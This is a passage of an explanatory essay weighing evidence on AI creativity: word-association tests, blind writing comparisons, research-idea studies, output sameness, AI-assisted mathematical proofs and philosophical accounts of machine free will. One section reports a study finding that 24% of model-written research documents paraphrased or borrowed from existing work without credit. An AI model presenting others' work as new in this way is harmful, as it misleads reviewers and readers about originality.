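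That last comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. The top half consists of people selected for their high scores on this same test, while a model's average includes its worst lists. Even if a model's lists varied in quality exactly as people's do, its average would fall below that of the top half. It is fairer to compare the best lists from each side. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* compared the top ends of both distributions and did find people ahead there, though neither side had an advantage on average.

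Models have a clearer lead over the average person on other tests. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models were ahead in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. They warn that part of this lead depends on fluency (the number of answers given) and that the best-scoring people still do better than the models.

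The word task probably doesn't measure creativity in models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle wrote two programs with no creative ability. One picked words at random from a dictionary database, and the other used knowledge of how to get a high score. Both beat every current model tested. The standard definition of creativity requires an answer to be both novel and suited to a purpose, but the task rewards only novelty. This matters less for people because, unlike computers, they find it hard to produce random words, so a high score may reflect a wide-ranging memory.

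Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked that the models were following the instructions. When they asked only for "a list of 10 words", every model scored lower. They also applied a similar measure of distance to short pieces of writing, and people scored higher than the models on haiku and film synopses. But a haiku traditionally keeps to images of nature, and people may have scored higher on haiku partly because they strayed from that rule.

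### Blind comparisons of writing

A better test of writing is to have readers choose between a human passage and a model's without knowing which is which. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used this test to compare 28 writers trained in leading American master's programmes with three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The writers and models worked from the researchers' detailed notes on what each passage should contain, and wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work.

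At first the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt. The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for quality and for closeness to the author's style. The general readers saw no difference in style and slightly preferred the models' writing. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. They estimate that trained readers then chose the model's passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, and that general readers chose it 80% and 70% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) apparently describes the same experiment with fewer general readers. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the extra training and AI writing in 62% after it.

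The extra training seems to have removed features of the models' writing that trained readers disliked, such as clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from the specially trained ones. For a typical author, the training and the text together cost $81.

David Cropley claimed that language models can never reach professional standards under current design principles. This experiment counts against his claim, because the specially trained model had the same design as the one that lost. However, the task was imitation, with the content already decided. The experiment shows that a model can explore an existing style about as well as a trained writer over a page or so, but not that it can invent a style or maintain that quality throughout a novel.

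Studies of whole stories have used very few stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three stories from literary journals with three that ChatGPT wrote along similar lines. According to *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* in The Indian Express, 2,587 people took part in their three experiments. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing, but rated any story higher if they believed a person had written it. With only three stories on each side, a different choice of human stories might have reversed the preference for ChatGPT's.

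The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog in which readers rated eight stories of about 350 words. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the readers preferred the AI stories to those by award-winning authors and couldn't reliably tell them apart. SmarterX describes another quiz, which compared a few sentences by writers such as Hilary Mantel and Cormac McCarthy with passages by Claude Opus 4.5. The writer Ben Mauk objected that judging single paragraphs is not how literature works. His objection applies to nearly all of these comparisons, since voice and argument in a book develop over thousands of words.

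### Research ideas before and after the work

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked specialists in language technology to review research proposals without telling them whether a person or a language model had written each one. The reviewers rated the model's proposals more novel than those of human experts. The model worked inside a program that looked up published papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament to choose the proposals that reviewers would read.

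A proposal can sound original and still lead nowhere. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that the experimenters had assigned to them at random, some from experts and some from the model. New reviews of the finished projects were much harsher on the model's ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in average rating, on a ten-point scale:

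| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers have to guess whether a proposed idea will work, but they can see the results once the project is finished. They overestimated the model's ideas, whose average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 at the proposal stage to 4.13 after completion, while the average for the experts' ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, so the model's ideas were not as good as they had looked, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse than the experts' ideas. The model was also from 2024.

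The novelty ratings fell too, which is odd because an idea doesn't become less new when an experiment fails. Perhaps reviewers who saw the method in full noticed how much it resembled earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models, rather than rate how novel they seemed. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased existing work, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. None of those documents credited the original, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

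People also reinvent existing methods, sometimes without knowing it, so the 24% would be more informative alongside a figure for human proposals. But it shows that a reviewer's impression of novelty is weak evidence that an idea is new. Models are trained on far more text than any reviewer has read, and an idea from an obscure paper will look original to someone who hasn't seen it.

### One good answer and a thousand similar ones

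The model in the Stanford study also repeated itself, so only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. Also in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar problem when people wrote with AI. They let some writers get ideas from GPT-4 for very short stories. Readers rated those stories as more creative on average than stories by people working alone, but the stories were also more like one another.

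*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' replies are when no human writer is involved. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the replies using the same kind of cosine as the word task, but for whole texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to one request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

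The right comparison for a similarity of 0.8 is how similar two good answers to the same request would be anyway. Replies to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues call that only a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", which express different ideas but are both short English metaphors about time. Such pairs typically score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. In Jiang's data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even at a setting meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore still more alike than the stricter comparison would predict, but by less than it first appeared.

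Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of the replies, and to pickpockets, glaciers, candles and other things in the rest. The researchers point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of human writers might also favour it. They tried to collect human answers to three requests, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

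The word task does have a human comparison. The most common word in people's lists was "car", in 1.4% of them. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%. These models are far more repetitive than a large group of people.

The formula scores each list by the distances between its own words, so if GPT-4 wrote the same excellent list 500 times, every copy would get the same excellent score. Similarly, readers who judge one story at a time compare it with what they have read before, not with the stories the model gives other people. A story can therefore seem creative to them even if the model has written a thousand like it. A teacher who marks thirty essays from the same chatbot will notice that they are alike.

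The claim that models lack creativity could mean that no single output is creative or that the outputs as a whole lack variety. The ratings count against the first claim, at least for short work in existing styles. The second is largely true of current chatbots, but it compares one model with thousands of different people. A model starts each conversation with no memory of the others. A poet who forgot each metaphor as soon as she wrote it would probably repeat herself too if we asked her 500 times for one about time, and we wouldn't conclude that her first was uncreative. The repetition matters mainly because millions of people use the same few models, so they may get a narrower range of ideas than they would from one another.

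### Restoring variety

Much of the sameness comes from the training that follows pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it partly to typicality bias, which is human raters' tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. Training on their ratings makes a model more likely to give the expected answer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through successive stages of this training. It found that the same training method reduced variety differently depending on the data, and that the loss was in the models' weights rather than a result of writing out reasoning before answering.

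If later training causes the loss of variety, undoing some of that training should help. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that returning a block of a network's layers to their state after pretraining made answers substantially more varied while keeping their quality high. A simpler method, verbalized sampling, changes only the request. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for several, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording their requests, for instance by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This made the replies measurably more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

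These results make sameness a poor argument that language models can never be creative, since developers can change how much of it there is. It does weaken the case for creativity by variation and selection, though. The 95% chance of finding a good draft among 3,000 depended on the drafts being independent. If they are versions of just ten ideas, and one idea in a thousand is good, the chance is

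$$1-(1-0.001)^{10}\approx 0.01$$

The same problem arises in mathematics and programming, where a program can check every answer. *PRISM* (2026) notes that models tend to repeat the same solution patterns in these fields, which limits how much they gain from extra attempts.

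## New results in mathematics and science

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised nearly everything people had written down. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice two causes of the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints the question. The economist who posted it had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 he was less sure.

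Published work does contain unnoticed connections of this kind. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, read that fish oil makes blood less viscous. He also read that people with Raynaud's disease, which makes the fingers cold and numb, tend to have unusually viscous blood. No paper had connected the two facts. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later gave his idea some support. The essayist Gwern suggests in *ai daydreaming* that models miss such links because they have no equivalent of daydreaming. A chatbot computes only when someone sends it a request, so it doesn't look for links between papers that nobody has asked about.

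Since 2023, companies and researchers have announced many discoveries by language models. What each one shows depends on who chose the problem, supplied the method and checked the result, and on whether someone had already published it.

### Generating and checking

One of the earliest results came in December 2023 from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature*. The best-known problem it worked on resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection mathematicians had found contained 496. FunSearch found one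 with 512.

It works in a loop:

1. The researchers write a program that builds a collection by adding cards one at a time, skipping any card that would complete a set. They leave one short function open, which decides the order in which the program tries the cards.
2. The system takes two of the best versions of this function so far and puts them in a prompt, the better one last.
3. A language model writes a new version.
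4. A computer runs the new version and counts the cards in the collection it produces. The system discards versions that crash.
5. The system stores the rest with their scores and returns to step 2. It keeps several separate populations so that one early success doesn't take over the search.

The loop ran on the order of a million times, and the model's weights never changed. The search was more than brute force because the model proposed changes that were likely to make sense, whereas random changes to a program nearly always produce one that doesn't run. The scoring program, which makes no mistakes, then picked out the few changes that helped. This is the variation and selection that Campbell's theory describes.

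AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same kind of loop but can rewrite much longer programs. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48, using complex numbers. The language model kept improving a program that searched for the 48 products numerically, rather than writing them down itself. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying everything out.

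Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method works on blocks within blocks, so the saving compounds. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, a program applies the method at five levels, which takes 48<sup>5</sup>, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of 49<sup>5</sup>, or about 282 million.

Whether the result was new depends on a condition that is easy to leave out. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on the identity

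$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2=(x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1)-x_1x_2-y_1y_2$$

which replaces two multiplications with one, plus two corrections that the rest of the calculation can reuse. For 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers it needs 32 products and 16 corrections, which also makes 48. But the identity assumes that *xy* equals *yx*. That is true of numbers and false of blocks, so Winograd's trick doesn't work on blocks within blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does, and nobody had managed that in 48 before.

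In both cases people chose the problem and wrote the test, and the model supplied ideas for the code. These results go beyond what Patel had observed, but he was asking for connections that no one had told the model to look for.

### Old answers to open problems

A correct result may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

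Finding those papers was useful because Bloom had missed them, and recognising a solution in a paper that uses different terms takes some skill. But it was retrieval, which critics say is all the models can do. The episode also shows that it can be hard for anyone to tell a new result from an old one, as Gupta and Pruthi found with research proposals.

### A formula for gluons

In early 2026, GPT-5.2 found a formula in theoretical physics. A group of physicists wanted to calculate the likelihood of certain collisions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. They had worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, but the expressions were long and had no obvious pattern. As Franceschelli and Musolesi describe it, the model simplified the expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a general formula. Another version of the model reasoned its way to the same formula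 and produced a proof. The physicists then checked the formula by other methods.

The people chose the problem and prepared the cases. The model found the general rule, which was not in its training text. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider this closer to induction than to abduction, and closer to extrapolation than to the hyperpolation they require for transformational creativity. That seems right for the model's guess at the rule. The proof, however, covers every number of gluons without assuming that the pattern continues, so anyone who says that language models only do induction has to account for it.

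### The Navier–Stokes problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem; a much more famous one followed within four months.

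The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down and predict, for instance, an infinite speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI published a proof that the equations can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth force drives it. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The institute had posed the problem in four versions, and OpenAI said its system had established the two that amount to a disproof.

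OpenAI's researchers chose the problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They tried an unreleased model on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that checks that each step of a mathematical argument follows from the earlier ones.

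Who supplied the method is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that he believed OpenAI had received a tip about their approach. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs and acknowledges that they were first on the Euler equations. According to The Pioneer, the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't settle the dispute. If the agents did start from the pair's approach, humans did part of the hardest work, though a proof would still have been far off.

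The proof's Lean code compiles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seem to agree that the proof is correct. But he complained that the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how its ideas connect with anything else. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Agents showed the same weakness on EurekaBench, where they predicted well but gave scientists little insight.

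In November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger claim, that a fluid can break down in this way with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they have not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that nobody outside the team had checked the proof when the result was announced.

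### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, most of them written by the same unreleased model. This time the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, which suggests that thousands of agents are not always necessary. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, compared with NPR's estimate of $6 million to $10 million for Navier–Stokes.

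By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions would be about 6% of the 4,000 problems. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much theory. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

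Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI repaired fourteen more. Nobody knows whether these seventeen are the only faulty manuscripts among the 722. If they are, the number isn't alarming, since human mathematicians also publish proofs that need repair. About 42% of the main results have a complete proof in Lean, though Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives the number as 127, or about a third. Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems.

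Mathematicians who have read some of the papers disagree about their quality. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports both opinions. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof.

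Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. They would be some of the best evidence about what it can't do. The critics' case would be strong if the failures all needed a new concept and the successes all used existing techniques, and weak if there were no such pattern.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

One of the October results was a step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers with the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these points lie on the line where the real part is exactly one half. If so, the primes stray as little as possible from their average spacing. OpenAI's manuscript claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote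 that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had made four checks:

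- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of them come with proofs of their own that they can't accept a false one.

Leech and colleagues found that the October results lacked the first check. Hindustan Times wrote that no outsider had yet reported confirming the statement, but the certification shows that an outsider had done so for the Riemann Hypothesis.

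The prize will take longer, because the Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and no journal had published a complete human-readable account.

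According to Alpöge, he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. He said that he was not an expert in those parts of the argument and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". So the method came partly from him, but the steps that everyone else had failed to find seem to have come largely from Claude.

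It is unclear how creative the proof is. Early reviewers say that a central idea is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures to the whole numbers. These conjectures include a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis for finite number systems, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s. Mathematicians had long hoped to transfer the methods, so the goal was not new. But many had tried to reach it, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that mathematicians value such problems because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Someone will have to read the argument to find out whether it contains either.

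There may also be a human proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. The AI proof is longer, but they could certify it sooner because a computer could check it.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, borrowing an image from his colleague Daniel Litt, compared what Alpöge had done to finding the volume with the proof in a library that holds every possible book. The comparison is meant to give Alpöge less credit than an author would get, but finding the right text among all possible ones is the hard part.

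### Where no program can check the answer

In mathematics, an agent can make a thousand wrong attempts and keep the one that passes a proof checker such as Lean. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent, as Hindustan Times points out, so in those fields no program can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

Patel's example was a medical cure. Even if a model lists a hundred possible cures, somebody still has to test them on patients, as happened with Swanson's fish oil. The Stanford study of research ideas shows why tests matter, because reviewers overestimated the model's proposals until other researchers carried them out. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that models will soon make the discoveries Patel asked about.

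### Answering questions and asking them

A critic can accept all of these results and still say that the models only answer questions that people posed. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued before most of these results that real breakthroughs come from asking challenging new questions and doubting common assumptions. He called what the models do "manifold filling", or filling gaps in what people already know.

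At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence will coincide with "true creativity", according to the Observer (2026). He meant that a system could formulate the right questions and hypotheses as well as solve a conjecture. He said that this ability separates great scientists from good ones.

The good scientists in Hassabis's comparison are intelligent too. Most doctoral students get their topic from a supervisor, and many researchers spend their careers on problems that others set. Andrew Wiles proved a claim that Pierre de Fermat had written in a margin more than 350 years earlier. Grigori Perelman proved a conjecture that Henri Poincaré had raised in 1904. Nobody concludes that Wiles and Perelman lack intelligence, or even creativity, because someone else posed the problems they solved. If intelligence required passing Hassabis's test,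 most people would not be intelligent.

The critics have a stronger argument when they say that a good question can contain much of the discovery. Before Riemann could state his hypothesis, he had to see that the zeros of a function control the spacing of the primes. Anyone who gives a model this hypothesis also gives it that insight. The 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed likewise reflect generations of human judgment about which questions make sense and are worth pursuing, so solving them doesn't show that a model could have compiled the list.

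But proving a hard theorem also involves asking questions, because a mathematician has to think of intermediate statements that nobody has posed and decide which of them are worth proving. Much of the difficulty of the Riemann Hypothesis lay in finding and choosing these statements, and by Alpöge's account Claude did a good deal of that work. There is no record yet of a model raising a question that opens up a new field, as Einstein did when he asked what he would see if he could chase a beam of light.

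The October manuscripts may include some smaller examples. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI may also have had a model collect questions from published papers, which would take less originality. Infobae says that OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. The prompts would show where the questions came from, but the company has published them for only ten of the proofs.

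## Free will and starting actions unprompted

If OpenAI's model did think up some of those questions itself, it showed initiative, because it took up goals that nobody had given it. Critics who say that language models don't act of their own accord often mean, more broadly, that the models have no free will.

Free will is roughly the ability to choose between actions so that the choice is one's own. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone could have it if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think so. On their view, a woman who takes the train because she dislikes driving acts freely, even if someone could have predicted it, since her own preference led to the action and nobody forced her. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) think that people have free will and that it rules out determinism,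 so the past doesn't fix every human choice. Sceptics think that nobody has free will.

People easily confuse free will with agency, initiative and consciousness. Agency is the ability to pursue goals by acting, and a wasp building a nest has it. A clerk who only does what his manager tells him shows no initiative, but he could refuse, so he has as much free will as the manager. A sleepwalker who gets up and makes a sandwich has started something unasked, but a court wouldn't treat it as a free choice. Consciousness means having experiences, such as pain, and a patient who wakes during surgery while paralysed by a drug is conscious but can't act. An argument that models are not conscious therefore doesn't settle whether they can choose, or whether they ever start anything unprompted.

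### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions that he thinks are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
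3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List builds on Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and goals if crediting it with them is the best way to predict what it does. List prefers to treat a good explanation as evidence that the things it refers to are real. He thinks we can believe that a system makes choices if this explains its behavior, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move.

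Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest train that will get her to Lyon by noon. It finds one for €29 that arrives at 12:40 and one for €45 that arrives at 11:30, and it books the second. The simplest explanation is that it had a goal and some information about trains. It also had alternatives, since the website would have sold it either ticket. For causal control, List requires that the agent would not have booked the 11:30 train without intending to, and that with this intention it would still have booked it in slightly different circumstances. An engineer could test something close to this by changing the arrival times, and then by changing only the order in which the trains appear. An agent could fail the second test, because language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

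List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. The description "an agent comparing two trains" fits countless exact states of the computer, which may differ in the random numbers or the wording of a web page. In some of these states the agent goes on to buy one ticket, and in others it buys the other. So the agent has two possibilities at the level of goals and beliefs, even if the exact state of every circuit allows only one. But a coin described only as "tossed" also has two possible outcomes, and it makes no choice because it has no goals. List's account therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions.

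List denies free will to a chess computer because we can explain its moves just as well by a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. This is an awkward criterion, because nobody can follow a modern chess program's calculations by hand, and players naturally explain its moves by what it is trying to do. If researchers one day learn to explain a language model's output circuit by circuit, it would also be odd to say that agents had lost their free will as a result. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of free will, but then he needs to say more about what separates the agent from the chess computer.

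### Martela's case for functional free will

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied List's conditions to two agents in 2025. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes them. One is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things with them. The other is Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

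Voyager uses a language model to propose its next task, such as making a stone pickaxe. It writes a short program to do the task, corrects it when the game reports an error, and stores the programs that work. Martela argues that we can't understand or predict this behaviour without assuming that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He says in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will".

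In the abstract of his paper, reprinted in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025), he claims only that the agents have what he calls functional free will. He distinguishes this from physical free will, in which intentions would alter the physical chain of causes, and doesn't claim that the agents have physical free will or are conscious. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, takes a similar approach to language models themselves, using a definition based on responding to reasons and on aligned values.

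One objection is that a useful way of predicting something need not be a true description of it. Sailors, for example, can navigate well by assuming that the stars turn around the Earth. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly argues that any judgment about a system's agency has to consider how it is built as well as how it behaves. This matters for Voyager because its developers told the model in its prompt that its ultimate goal was to discover as many different things as possible, so Voyager chose the pickaxe but not the aim it served. Spitenik adds little evidence because it is an imaginary drone, and readers know only what Martela wrote about it.

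The objection about the prompt doesn't refute Martela, though, since none of the three conditions requires a system to choose its ultimate goals. It shows that his functional free will is less than what many critics mean when they deny that machines have free will.

### Determinism and random sampling

Anyone who knows a model's weights, the prompt and the random numbers the program will use can in principle calculate the reply in advance. A critic can argue from this that models lack free will by using the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. It holds that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth, and since we control neither, we don't control our actions. That argument is about people and applies to models in the same way, so a critic who uses it only against models has to show why people are exempt.

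The program usually picks each token at random, but this doesn't make the model free. Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, writes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". If a random event in a nerve makes a woman's arm jerk, we wouldn't say that she chose to move it.

So libertarians have to explain why chance helps people. The American philosopher Robert Kane gave the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggested that this conflict makes the processes in her brain undetermined, and that whichever way she decides, she does it for her own reasons and because she was trying to. Suppose a model has written out reasons for stopping and reasons for going on, and gives each answer a probability of one half, and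 a quantum device supplies the random number used to choose between them. Kane could still say that the model isn't trying to do anything. That may be right, but then the model lacks effort or desire, since it already has the indeterminism Kane requires.

Keshet argues, without relying on determinism, that moral responsibility requires commitments, and that commitments require thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but hasn't made a mistake. He thinks a language model's words are about things only in this way. In his view, one sign of this is that a model's output may support keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, with the model unable to reconcile the two.

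Keshet adds that his conclusion holds even for compatibilists, because models follow statistical correlations and don't respond to reasons. But following correlations doesn't rule out responding to reasons. The agent that booked the train would have booked the cheaper one if it had arrived in time, which is responding to a reason, at least in its behaviour. Similarly, describing a brain as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals doesn't show that its owner ignores reasons. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning. His example of the promises is better evidence. A friend can remind a person of what she said last week, but a model in a new conversation has no record of what it said earlier unless someone supplies one.

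### Waiting for a prompt

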